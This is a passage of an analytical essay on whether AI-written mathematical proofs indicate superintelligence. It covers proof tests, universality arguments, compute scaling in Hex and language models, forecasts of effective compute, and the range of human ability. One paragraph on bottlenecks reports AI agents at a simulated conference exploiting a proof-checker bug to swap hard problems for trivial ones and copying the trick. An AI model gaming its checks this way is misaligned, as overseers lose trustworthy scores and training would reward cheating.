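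Go players seem to have learned from AI on a larger scale. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after programs such as AlphaGo surpassed them, and they also played more moves that nobody had tried before. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' favourite openings. The professionals are still much weaker than the best programs, so people can learn some of a system's ideas without matching its ability.

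### Tests for a deeper mind

Gowers proposed a test in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes announcement. According to Gamburd, Gowers thought AI's successes so far were mostly counterexamples, found through wide knowledge and by exploring paths people would consider unlikely to work. He would be more impressed by theorems proved by "new and surprising" methods that, like the best human mathematics, later come to seem natural. Gamburd doesn't think anyone has yet applied this test to OpenAI's 166 pages.

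A proof passes Gowers's test only if people come to understand it. An AI system's proof would fail if it used a beautiful method that no human could ever appreciate. So people can use the test to identify great mathematics of a human kind, but not to recognise a mind whose best ideas they can't follow, which is the kind of mind that the inference to superintelligence is about.

The mathematician Peter Sarnak's AlphaZero Test doesn't have this problem. Just as AlphaZero taught itself chess, a theorem-proving program would have to work without any outside data or theory, and Sarnak would ask it whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. Srinivasa Ramanujan's 1916 conjecture is about the size of the numbers in a certain infinite series. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using theories that other mathematicians had spent decades building. Sarnak predicts that the program would fail, because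 it would have to develop such theories itself.

A program that passed this test would be an extraordinary mathematician, but failing it would show little. Even Deligne, who proved the Ramanujan conjecture, built on earlier mathematics and would fail. The test compares one program with several generations of people, so it is closer to the strict definition of superintelligence than to Bostrom's.

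Gamburd uses Sarnak's distinction to argue that OpenAI's agents were more like Stockfish than AlphaZero. Stockfish is a chess program that extends human theory, and the agents similarly started from published work, including that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Experts now doubt that the proof follows the pair's method, which weakens part of this argument. But the agents certainly learned from human mathematics in training, so they still fail Sarnak's conditions.

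AI systems may also use concepts that people can't form. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish these from ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them. They argue that a language model may represent distinctions that no human concept adequately captures, and that researchers could locate such a representation and measure its effects without being able to say what it means.

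Pierucci and colleagues argue formally that an idealised model's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no description. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that any model uses such a property. An equally idealised human brain would also have indescribable properties. They also say that their claim is about a model's internal organisation, not its intelligence. A dog can presumably distinguish smells in ways that people have no concepts for, but this doesn't make it more intelligent than people. So even a proof that relied on a concept no human could form would not by itself show that its author was more intelligent in general.

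### How much an unreadable proof should change the odds

Suppose the AI that wrote the proof is either a deeper mind, with better mathematical judgement than any human, or a prolific one, with judgement no better than a good mathematician's but far more time and labour. Suppose also that the chance of a deeper mind was 0.20 before anyone tried to read the proof, and that a deeper mind writes unreadable proofs with probability 0.8 and a prolific one with probability 0.6.

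Out of 1,000 such authors, 200 are deeper minds and 800 are prolific. Unreadable proofs come from 160 of the deeper minds and 480 of the prolific authors, 640 in all. An unreadable proof therefore raises the probability that its author is a deeper mind from 0.20 to 160/640, or 0.25.

The figures are illustrative, and the result depends most on the 0.6. If prolific authors wrote unreadable proofs only one time in ten, the same calculation would give 0.67. But McCune's program, the children's mathematics in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment and the first version of the Riemann code all suggest that an author with no reason to write clearly will often be hard to follow, whether or not the work is deep.

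Further unreadable proofs add less evidence than they seem to, because systems trained in the same way tend to write badly for the same reason. Five unreadable proofs would raise the probability from 0.20 to about 0.51 if each were independent evidence, but after the first one we should expect the next four to be unreadable on either hypothesis.

A much better test would be to have the system explain its proof as well as it can. Specialists would get a well-organised account, a year to study it, and the chance to ask the system questions. Suppose the probability that they still couldn't follow the proof is 0.5 if the author is a deeper mind and 0.02 if it is merely prolific. Their failure would raise the probability that the author is a deeper mind from 0.20 to 0.86, and their success would lower it to 0.11. Alpöge and Claude's 250,000 unreleased pages of explanation wouldn't work for this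 test because they are far too long for anyone to read.

It also helps to know how much searching the system did. If a proof needs a long list of hints and a single agent finds it in an afternoon, neither labour nor luck is a good explanation, however easy the proof is to read. Labour and luck are both good explanations if 10,000 agents find it after abandoning hundreds of thousands of other paths. OpenAI presumably has records of what its agents tried on the Navier–Stokes problem, and could publish how many attempts led nowhere.

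## If only computation separates human from superhuman ability, is the distance short?

Suppose the systems behind the proofs of 2026 have every kind of ability that the best mathematicians have, and simply run faster and in more copies. Superintelligence would then be close only if no mind could have a kind of ability that people lack, and if the amount of computation still missing were small. There is a serious argument for the first condition, but it implies almost nothing about the second.

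### The universality argument

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if given a description of it. An ordinary computer could do the same if it never ran out of memory. A patient person with unlimited paper and time could too, because following the rules takes no insight. An AI system is a program, so a person could in principle carry out every step of its computation by hand.

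Scott Aaronson made this argument in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, years before his debate with Pinker. He could not accept that future AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. That would be like expecting some computers to surpass Turing machines as much as Turing machines surpass devices with a small fixed memory, and none do. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower. Aaronson agreed that a human who thought 10,000 times faster than we do would be impressive, but he thought we could still understand what such a mind did by replaying it "in extreme slow motion".

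A person can carry out the steps of a program without understanding it, but the physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human understanding is universal too. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a mind that can create explanations at all can in principle create and understand any explanation that any other mind can. A superhuman AI could then differ from us only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with computers. The LessWrong post that expects AI's advantage to be a massive quantitative gap makes a similar argument. If a concept is too big for a person's working memory, the person can use paper or a laptop, and with enough time no concept seems impossible to understand.

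None of them uses the argument to show that superintelligence is near. Deutsch has long held that building a universal explainer will take a philosophical breakthrough, which more computing power won't supply. Aaronson's post explained why he expected the singularity, a point at which technology transforms the world beyond recognition, to be a long way off. If forced to guess, he wrote, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia". That guess now looks much too long. Yudkowsky objected in a comment at the time that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. But the strength of the universality argument doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

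### A fast dog and a small working memory

Turing's kind of universality is too easy to achieve to show much about intelligence. A cheap pocket computer with unlimited extra storage could run any program that the largest data centre can run, but nobody concludes that the two are nearly equal. The argument therefore has to rest on Deutsch's claim about understanding, which isn't a theorem. It is also unclear which people that claim covers. If we gave every adult eternal youth and a laptop, some would presumably rediscover quantum mechanics and others never would. So either some people fall below the threshold or there is no sharp threshold, and either way it is harder to be sure that no higher level of understanding exists.

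The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the best-known counterexample in his 1993 essay on the singularity. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. Deutsch could answer that people have crossed the threshold of universality and dogs haven't. But he would then be accepting that minds can differ in kind, so he would have to show that there isn't a second threshold above us.

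People usually cite Vinge's example of a sped-up dog's mind to argue that superintelligence could be far beyond us, but it also counts against the view that superintelligence is near. If present AI systems lack some ability that research needs, running them faster or in greater numbers might help no more than speeding up the dog.

Even if human and superhuman minds differ only in degree, a large enough difference can have the same effect as a difference in kind. Suppose a scientist knows 1,000 facts and a discovery depends on noticing that some of them fit together. Checking all 499,500 pairs at a minute each would take about four working years, so a determined person could do it. Checking all the groups of three, of which there are about 166 million, would take nearly 1,400 working years. A person with a notebook can examine any one group but will never get through them all. A mind 10,000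 times faster could finish in about seven weeks.

The same goes for working through an AI system's reasoning by hand. If a model performs a trillion multiplications to produce one token, a person doing one multiplication a minute, without sleep, would need 1.9 million years for each token. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem would take about 18 million times the age of the universe. Mathematicians have much better ways to study a proof, but the example shows that a distance can be very long even if only computation separates the two ends.

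### What a large speed-up buys

How much a speed-up helps depends on how quickly the computation a problem requires grows with its size. A search through every combination of n yes-or-no choices has to check 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. Making a computer 10^15 (a million billion) times faster lets it handle only about 50 more choices in the same time, because 2^50 is about 10^15. If it could handle 80 before, it can now handle about 130.

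Now suppose the work grows as n cubed, as it does for many calculations with large tables of numbers. Doubling the size multiplies the work by eight. The cube root of 10^15 is 100,000, so the faster computer can handle problems 100,000 times as large. If the original computer could handle a table with a thousand rows, the faster one can handle a table with 100 million.

Research includes tasks of both kinds. Checking a proof in Lean takes little computation, and the amount depends mostly on the proof's length. Finding a proof by blindly trying combinations of Gowers's hints is like the search through 2^n possibilities, although a researcher who recognises promising paths early needs far fewer tries.

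Chess shows how much good judgement can reduce the computation a problem requires. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails at chess, and that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible moves is too large to explore. Yet programs play far better than any person with a modest amount of computation, because they have learned which moves to ignore. The same may hold for much of science. But Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems nobody can say in advance how good a shortcut will be, so the only way to know may be to find one and run it.

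They also describe simple learning algorithms that would, in theory, reach superintelligence and go well beyond it with enough computation. In practice, the amount needed soon becomes impossibly large. So, in theory, even some very crude programs lack only computation.

### Returns to computation in board games

Board games are good for measuring how extra computation affects ability, because the score is objective and a program can practise against itself as much as needed. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones used the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells, and varied the size of the programs and how long they trained. He then played saved versions of the programs against one another in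 roughly 700 million matches, and compared the best ones with a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

The results followed the same pattern on every board. Below some minimum amount of computation, the programs played no better than at random. Then they improved steadily, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation, until they reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Jones noticed that the odds would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of computation and the highest number won. He had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, as if a program had gained an important insight, but it never did.

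In Hex, each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed to learn perfect play by seven. Brute force would need much more. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be black, white or empty, so the number of possible arrangements grows about 129 million-fold. If the sevenfold rule continued, which nobody has tested, 10^15 times as much computation would extend perfect play from 9×9 boards to about 27×27. Those boards have nine times as many cells, so Hex falls somewhere between the two cases above.

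Beating an opponent almost every time would take far less computation than playing perfectly on a huge Hex board. On the steady part of the curve, a player with ten times its opponent's computation wins about 95 per cent of games, and one with a hundred times wins 99.7 per cent. If research were like Hex, a system that equalled the best scientists would need only a hundred times more computation to beat them almost every time. But a small advantage in Hex can win the whole game, while in research it may only lead to slightly better papers.

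### Slow or fast returns from the same data

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad uses evidence like this to argue that returns are poor. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each, computation grew exponentially over time while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require computation to grow even faster than exponentially. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

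But a straight line in Elo points can represent faster growth in playing strength, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares Elo with an older measure called Bradley–Terry strength. A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times out of four, and every 400 Elo points multiply strength by ten. Jones's gain of 500 points from a tenfold increase in computation therefore makes a player about 18 times as strong. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that strength also rises as a power of computation in Connect Four and Pentago. They estimated an exponent of roughly 1.3 for Jones's data, so strength grew faster than computation.

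Thorstad challenges his opponents to find a measure that shows exponential improvement, and Bradley–Terry strength is one. This doesn't settle the dispute, because we have no reason to think that intelligence is more like strength than like Elo. His other examples, weather prediction and oil modelling, are harder to answer this way because they aren't contests, so a forecaster can't gain much by being marginally better than a rival.

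Fogelson and colleagues think the right measure depends on what people value. Some measures have a maximum, such as the share of questions a model gets right. On these, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one that spends exponentially more, because both get close to the maximum. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computation no longer matters to anyone who only wants to beat people. On many measures without a maximum, the gap between the two developers never closes.

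### Returns in language models

Language models improve more slowly with added computation than Hex programs do, on the measure developers have studied most, average prediction error. This error falls roughly in proportion to C^−α, where C is training computation and α is a small positive number. For a widely used version of this law, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much computation. At that rate, a 10^15-fold increase in computation would reduce the error about 200-fold, for example from 10 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

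Small reductions in error rate may matter more than they seem to. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and a system fails if it gets one wrong. With an error rate of 1 per cent a step, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the system can manage, and that length has no obvious maximum.

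Still, effective compute would take about two years to grow 90-fold at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has found that this length doubles much more often than every two years. The 90-fold rule probably misses a good deal of recent progress. It describes a particular way of training models to predict text, and developers have since added training on the tasks themselves. Real steps aren't independent either, because an agent can notice a mistake and correct it.

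Developers can also use more computation when a model is running, by letting it think for longer or try many times. This works very well up to a point. Fogelson and colleagues report that success often follows the curve log(pass rate) = a·k^b, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative. If a model solves 10 per cent of problems on the first attempt and b is −0.3, it solves 32 per cent with ten attempts, 56 per cent with a hundred, 75 per cent with a thousand and 86 per cent with ten thousand. The last 11 points take nine times as many attempts as all the earlier gains combined. The calculation assumes a reliable checker, such as Lean.

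Extra attempts help a moderately capable model most, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), because a weak model mostly repeats its failures and a strong one has little left to gain. A model can be in that middle range for competition mathematics and still be too weak at long-term planning for extra attempts to help much. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that extra attempts eventually stop differing from one another, and that by default a model doesn't remember what it learned from one problem when it starts the next.

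Jones found that in the board game Hex, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much computation during play. This worked only up to a point, because extra computation during a game eventually stopped helping. Genewein and colleagues believe that today's language models have the same limit, and that more running time alone could not turn even a human-level AI into a superintelligence. They think running many copies as an organisation is more promising, though nobody knows how many kinds of problem this would work for.

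### Fifteen years, on one estimate

Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends to get their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. The amount of computation that the same money buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, and they warn that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

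At tenfold growth a year, a 10^15-fold increase takes 15 years. The table shows how much this depends on the three trends. For cases where investment stops growing, it uses Genewein and colleagues' cautious figure of fourfold a year for hardware and algorithms together.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to reach 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year, as one study found | 22.5-fold | 11 |
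| All three trends continue | 10-fold | 15 |
| Investment stops growing after seven years | 10-fold, then 4-fold | 20 |
| Investment stops growing now | 4-fold | 25 |
| Only hardware keeps improving | 1.5-fold | 85 |

Investment can't keep growing at this pace for 15 years, because it would rise about 930,000-fold. Starting from $100 billion a year, it would exceed the world's economic output in under eight years. So even if the other two trends hold, 20 years is more realistic than 15.

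If effective compute grew tenfold each year, even a billionfold gap would close in nine years. This is the best reason to think that a merely computational gap would close soon. But suppose that some problem required a blind search through every combination of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and present systems could handle 80. Closing that gap would take about 10^277 times as much computation, or 277 years of tenfold growth, and physical limits would stop that growth long before then.

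Much of the growth in effective compute comes from buying more chips, which lets a company run more copies of a model at once but doesn't make each copy faster. This could matter because, as Thorstad explains, if nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. A proof might split well among 10,000 agents, but a long chain of research steps that each depend on the last would not.

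### What could break the trend

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once: more computation, data and larger models; new kinds of algorithm; large groups of AI agents working together; and AI that improves AI. Past data supports a forecast only for the first. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence. They see the main question about the first route as whether the growth can last long enough.

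But Genewein and colleagues start from a system that already has human-level general ability. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's standard methods won't produce such a system without additions, such as continual learning from experience, much longer memory and sound decisions in changing situations. If so, present systems lack more than computation. Many researchers are working on these additions, and Genewein and colleagues think they might come gradually, without a dramatic change of method.

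They list seven possible bottlenecks, including this one, and don't claim to know whether any would stop progress or only slow it. Some would reduce the gains from each unit of computation. Developers may run out of good text to train on later this decade, and models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. Developers can partly address this by having a model search for better solutions than it would normally write and then training it on those, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games.

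AI trained on human writing may also be limited to recombining human concepts, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They consider it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as modern models, but all of it written before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has run this experiment at full scale. The unit-distance disproof doesn't settle the question either, because its ingredients were mostly in the literature already. Even if the barrier is real, large groups of such systems might still outperform human organisations.

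To improve AI systems, developers also need to measure improvement, which gets harder once the systems surpass the people who judge them. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. If developers had used the scores for training, they would have rewarded cheating.

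Other bottlenecks would slow the growth of computation. Besides money, data centres need energy and chips, and as models are spread over thousands of chips, moving data between the chips can take longer than the calculations. Governments or companies might also slow down on purpose after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between companies and countries discourages this.

Research may also get harder. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Maintaining the pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get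 harder, whoever works on them.

Genewein and colleagues reply that if computation grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. The 18-fold rise in difficulty took 43 years, or about 7 per cent a year, so computation would easily keep up if AI research got harder at the same rate. But it might get harder much faster, since algorithms have been improving faster than chips. The extra researchers would also use computation that their experiments need.

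Thorstad also disputes a more extreme prospect than superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. He argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above us as we are above mice. Such growth would have to continue through many rounds of improvement, and he is right that few trends do. One mid-twentieth-century model, fitted to the growth of the world's population, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Bostrom's definition requires only that a system exceed the best humans by a wide margin, which might take just a few more years of the present trend. In that case, most of the obstacles Thorstad describes would arise too late to prevent it.

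## How wide the range of human ability is

Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect AI to go quickly from the level of an average person to that of the best people, because they think the range of human ability is narrow. But a world chess champion will beat a beginner almost every time, and a few scientists produce far more than most of their colleagues. The range can be narrow in one unit and wide in another, so these differences don't necessarily contradict their view.

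The research group AI Impacts, in *The range of human intelligence*, distinguishes performance on tasks that people care about from development effort, which is how hard it is to build a machine that performs at a given level. Forecasts need development effort because, if an AI system has reached the level of an average person, we want to know how much more work will take it to the level of the best. Nobody has a unit for development effort, so people on both sides use other measures.

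### Possible units

An IQ score mostly shows a person's rank. Test makers set the average at 100 and scale the results so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning, the scores would look the same after the makers readjusted the test. IQ therefore can't show whether the range of human ability is wide or narrow.

Chess ratings have a more definite meaning. AI Impacts estimates that human ratings range from about 800 Elo points for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and calls this range conservative. By the Elo formula, a player 2,000 points behind would win about one game in 100,000. But a gap in Elo depends on the game as well as the players. Suppose Ann beats Bob in 60 per cent of their games, a gap of about 70 points. If they play matches of 101 games instead, she wins about 98 per cent of the matches, a gap of nearly 680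 points, although neither has improved.

Output is closer to what people care about. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were the largest group. A tenfold gap in output doesn't require a tenfold gap in any one ability. If publishing a paper takes five skills, and one scientist is 60 per cent better than another at each, these advantages could multiply to make the better scientist about ten times as productive (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5).

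Scott Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, compares humans with animals using the encephalization quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from chimpanzee to human looks smaller than the step from mouse to chimpanzee when measured as a ratio (3 against 5), but larger when measured as a difference (5 against 2). Alexander doesn't know which measure to use.

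Actual brain volumes raise the same problem. In a sample of 46 men, volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. Alexander concludes that the largest and smallest human brains differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. But his figures suggest that the human range is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres, than the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, which is at least 550. Volume is also a poor guide to an individual's ability, and Alexander expects most harmful mutations to make a brain less efficient without shrinking it.

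### Learning to pick the odd one out

Learning speed looks more promising, because people and animals can attempt the same task. In an oddity test, the subject sees three objects and gets a reward for choosing the one that doesn't match the other two. The experimenter counts the trials the subject needs before nearly always choosing correctly. People arguing online about Yudkowsky's diagram have cited figures from one such experiment in the 1960s. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138.

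The gap between the best humans and the children is 622 trials, slightly larger than the gap of 550 between the children and the chimpanzees. If we measure speed instead, the chimpanzees learn 0.76 tasks per thousand trials, the children 1.32 and the best humans 7.25. The first gap is then almost eleven times as large as the second.

The figures seem to come from a two-page paper that Strong, Drash and Hedges published in 1968. Their subjects took a hard version of the test, in which the two matching objects might share only a shape while all three objects differ in colour and size. Thomas and Frost (1983), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys*, report that only subjects with earlier practice at oddity problems passed this test. Passing meant getting 90 per cent right in two consecutive sessions of 30 trials, so even someone who saw the rule at once would need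 60 trials to pass.

The results also depend heavily on the procedure. In 1961 Irwin Bernstein gave apes and monkeys a similar test but required 90 per cent in only one session. His apes needed 530 to 640 trials, fewer than the children in the later study. Thomas and Frost warn that the two experiments differed too much for a close comparison, so this doesn't show that apes learn faster than children. But if changing the procedure can halve the figure for apes, it could change the human figures too.

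Noble and Thomas (1985), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, gave six kinds of oddity problem to 60 college students. The median student needed 9 trials on the easier kinds and 23.5 on the hardest, which resembles the kind that Strong, Drash and Hedges used. Students had to get only nine out of ten right, and more than a third did so in nine trials, the fewest possible, so the test can't show how far apart those students are.

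The students had also heard that they were looking for a "correct" object, which an animal has to find out for itself. In *Children's Performance on “Animal Tests” of Oddity*, Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) gave children a version of the task designed for monkeys, without spoken instructions. Those up to about six years old did worse than children of seven or eight, who matched adults. The children who had struggled mastered the task quickly once the researchers explained it. So the 760 trials probably measure, in part, how long young children take to work out what the game is. Perhaps the more important difference between a child and a chimpanzee is that someone can tell the child the rule.

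Some animals never learn the rule. In *Comparative studies in simple oddity learning* (1966), Strong and Hedges found that cats and raccoons did no better than chance after 4,800 trials, although Thomas and Frost think that using only nine objects may have confused the animals. If an animal can never learn a task, the number of trials it needs is infinite, and any human range looks tiny by comparison.

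Psychologists have long doubted that species can be compared on a single scale. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, describes the objection that each species' way of learning is an adaptation to its own environment, though he thinks comparing distant species can still be informative. Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, discusses evidence that primates are better than other animals at applying a rule learned in one type of task to another, but he sees no common dimension on which to compare such differences in kind.

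So the 1968 figures are very weak evidence. They also compare young children with the best humans, which mixes the effect of growing up with differences between adults.

### The evidence for a wide range

AI Impacts thinks the human range is large relative to the space below it, at least on tasks people care about. On almost any task, some people can't do it at all, some are superb, and the rest are spread in between. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Some pupils have to work ten times as hard as others to pass their classes. Programmers supposedly also vary about tenfold in productivity, though some people dispute this. Most of these comparisons leave out people who never entered the field, so the full range is probably wider.

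AI Impacts estimates that the fastest runners are twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. It also notes that in chess and other games, AI took decades to get from the level of poor human players to that of the best.

How wide the human range looks in these examples depends on the tasks chosen. A Putnam entrant who scores zero can still do a lot of mathematics, and all the entrants would score close to 100 per cent on a test of primary-school arithmetic. No animal plays chess, so the human range starts near the bottom of the scale and is bound to fill most of it. Rats can find their way through mazes, so on a maze test the human range would probably look much narrower.

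AI Impacts could reply that chess and mathematics resemble the work people want AI to do more than mazes do. That is a good reason to care about them, but it doesn't make them a fair measure of how much human minds differ.

Abilities with a natural zero give smaller ratios. In the 1930s, the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, compared the best and worst of every thousand people. The best usually did only two or three times as well as the worst.

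### Similar brains and faulty machines

Yudkowsky thinks the range is narrow mainly because human brains all have nearly the same design. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, published by AI Impacts, accepts this but argues that it implies very little about how hard it is to get an AI system from one human level to another. The cleverest people might have brains of the same design as everyone else's but with fewer faults.

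Grace asks us to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can go a few hundred miles an hour, while others barely move. You are building your own car, which is still slower than all of them. Reaching two miles an hour wouldn't mean your car will soon be fast, even though the slow rocket cars are so similar to the fast ones. A slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which you could fix in an afternoon, but your car lacks the design of a rocket car, which might take two centuries to develop.

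Small faults can add up to large differences in ability. If each fault reduced a person's performance by 1 per cent, someone with 100 more faults than another person would perform at about 37 per cent of the other's level (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), even if their brains had the same design.

One reason to expect such faults is that new harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect intelligence, people will differ in intelligence by an amount that depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them. We would therefore see a spread of ability whether designing a better brain was easy or nearly impossible.

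Grace adds that a dead person's brain can look much like a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass the living. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which is what matters. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains that look structurally similar can still differ in important ways.

The same reader suggested that computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace answered that you can fix a broken machine quickly only if you already have a good design, and the best AI is by definition the best design that anyone has. This answer looks weaker now than in 2015, because developers have since found that a model can improve greatly with more computation while its design stays much the same, as Pachocki describes. A small and a large language model may therefore be more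 like a slow and a fast rocket car than Grace expected.

Her argument still shows that we can't infer rapid progress from similar brains, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. AI Impacts also accepts this, saying that we can't conclude much about the pace of AI from the spread of human ability unless we know what causes that spread.

### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's evidence convincing, and considered several ways to reconcile them. One was Grace's idea that harmful mutations produce the differences between people. This didn't satisfy him, because he would still expect the gap between a mouse and an average person to be far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

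Another possibility is that human brains weren't built for tasks like chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one inside the game, but it runs very slowly despite the powerful computer. Bad chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while good ones have learned to use more of the brain's power directly. This would explain why grandmasters say they just "see" patterns on the board.

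If so, the wide range in chess mainly shows how much people differ in applying their brains to an unnatural task. But Alexander points out that driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do. Yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

Alexander also considered whether AI only appears to spend a long time in the human range because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars had faster reactions than people but coped badly with ice. Even after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people were better at some parts of the game. Alexander thought this was true but was surprised that the average of very good and very bad so often fell within the human range. One reader replied that people only compare humans and computers when both have a chance. Nobody holds spreadsheet-compiling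 contests between them, because the computers would win easily.

Alexander thought the best explanation was that people are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot would still be much cleverer than a chimpanzee, but most of the scale would lie within the human range. He compared people to whales, which account for most of the variation in size among animals. The numbers are invented, and Alexander called the conclusion "shocking" but accepted it, mainly because he couldn't think of a better one.

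The explanations don't exclude one another. Mutations could cause some of the spread, and unnatural tasks could exaggerate it.

### Ability and training

Most measures of the human range combine what people are born with and what they have learned. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the variation in performance comes from general ability and how much from learning or other qualities, such as persistence. A thousand years ago most people couldn't read or do written arithmetic, and now most can, although human brains have hardly changed. A chess beginner who practises for several years might raise their rating from 800 to 1,800, which is half of the range AI Impacts gives.

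Another of Alexander's readers made a similar point about the abstract puzzles in intelligence tests. A newborn can't distinguish the shapes, while an adult sees them at once because the adult has learned to group what the eye takes in. The reader thought Einstein's advantage over an average person might also come from a few more layers of learned patterns.

If training explains most of the difference between people, their innate ability could vary little even though their performance varies widely. An AI system with only an average person's talent for learning might then cross the whole human range quickly, since it could practise for the equivalent of thousands of years without any change in its design. But if the best mathematicians have some rare talent that practice can't supply, the same system might stop well below them. We can't tell which is true from the evidence on chess and research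 output, because it measures only the combined effect of talent and training.

### Narrow in one unit, wide in another

The table shows how the same question gets different answers in different units.

| Measure | Difference among people | Difference between the lowest of those people and chimpanzees | Suggests the human range is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume, by subtraction | 450 cubic centimetres | At least 550 | Fairly narrow |
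| Brain volume, by ratio | 1.4 times | At least 2.1 times | Narrow |
| Trials needed in the oddity test | 622 | 550 | Fairly wide |
| Tasks learned per thousand trials | 5.9 | 0.55 | Very wide |
| Chess rating | 2,000 points | Chimpanzees can't play | Wide, but with nothing below to compare |
| Research output | About tenfold | Chimpanzees do no research | Wide, but with nothing below to compare |

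The wide and narrow findings are compatible because small differences in skill can produce large differences in output. One scientist may be 60 per cent better than another at each skill and produce ten times as much.

Neither figure measures how much development effort separates an AI system at one scientist's level from one at the other's. If adding computation steadily improves all five skills, closing the tenfold gap might take only a few times more computation. If it improves only four of them, closing the last part of the gap could require a new idea. Forecasts depend on this development effort, and showing that the human range is narrow in brain design or wide in chess doesn't measure it.

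### Above a narrow range

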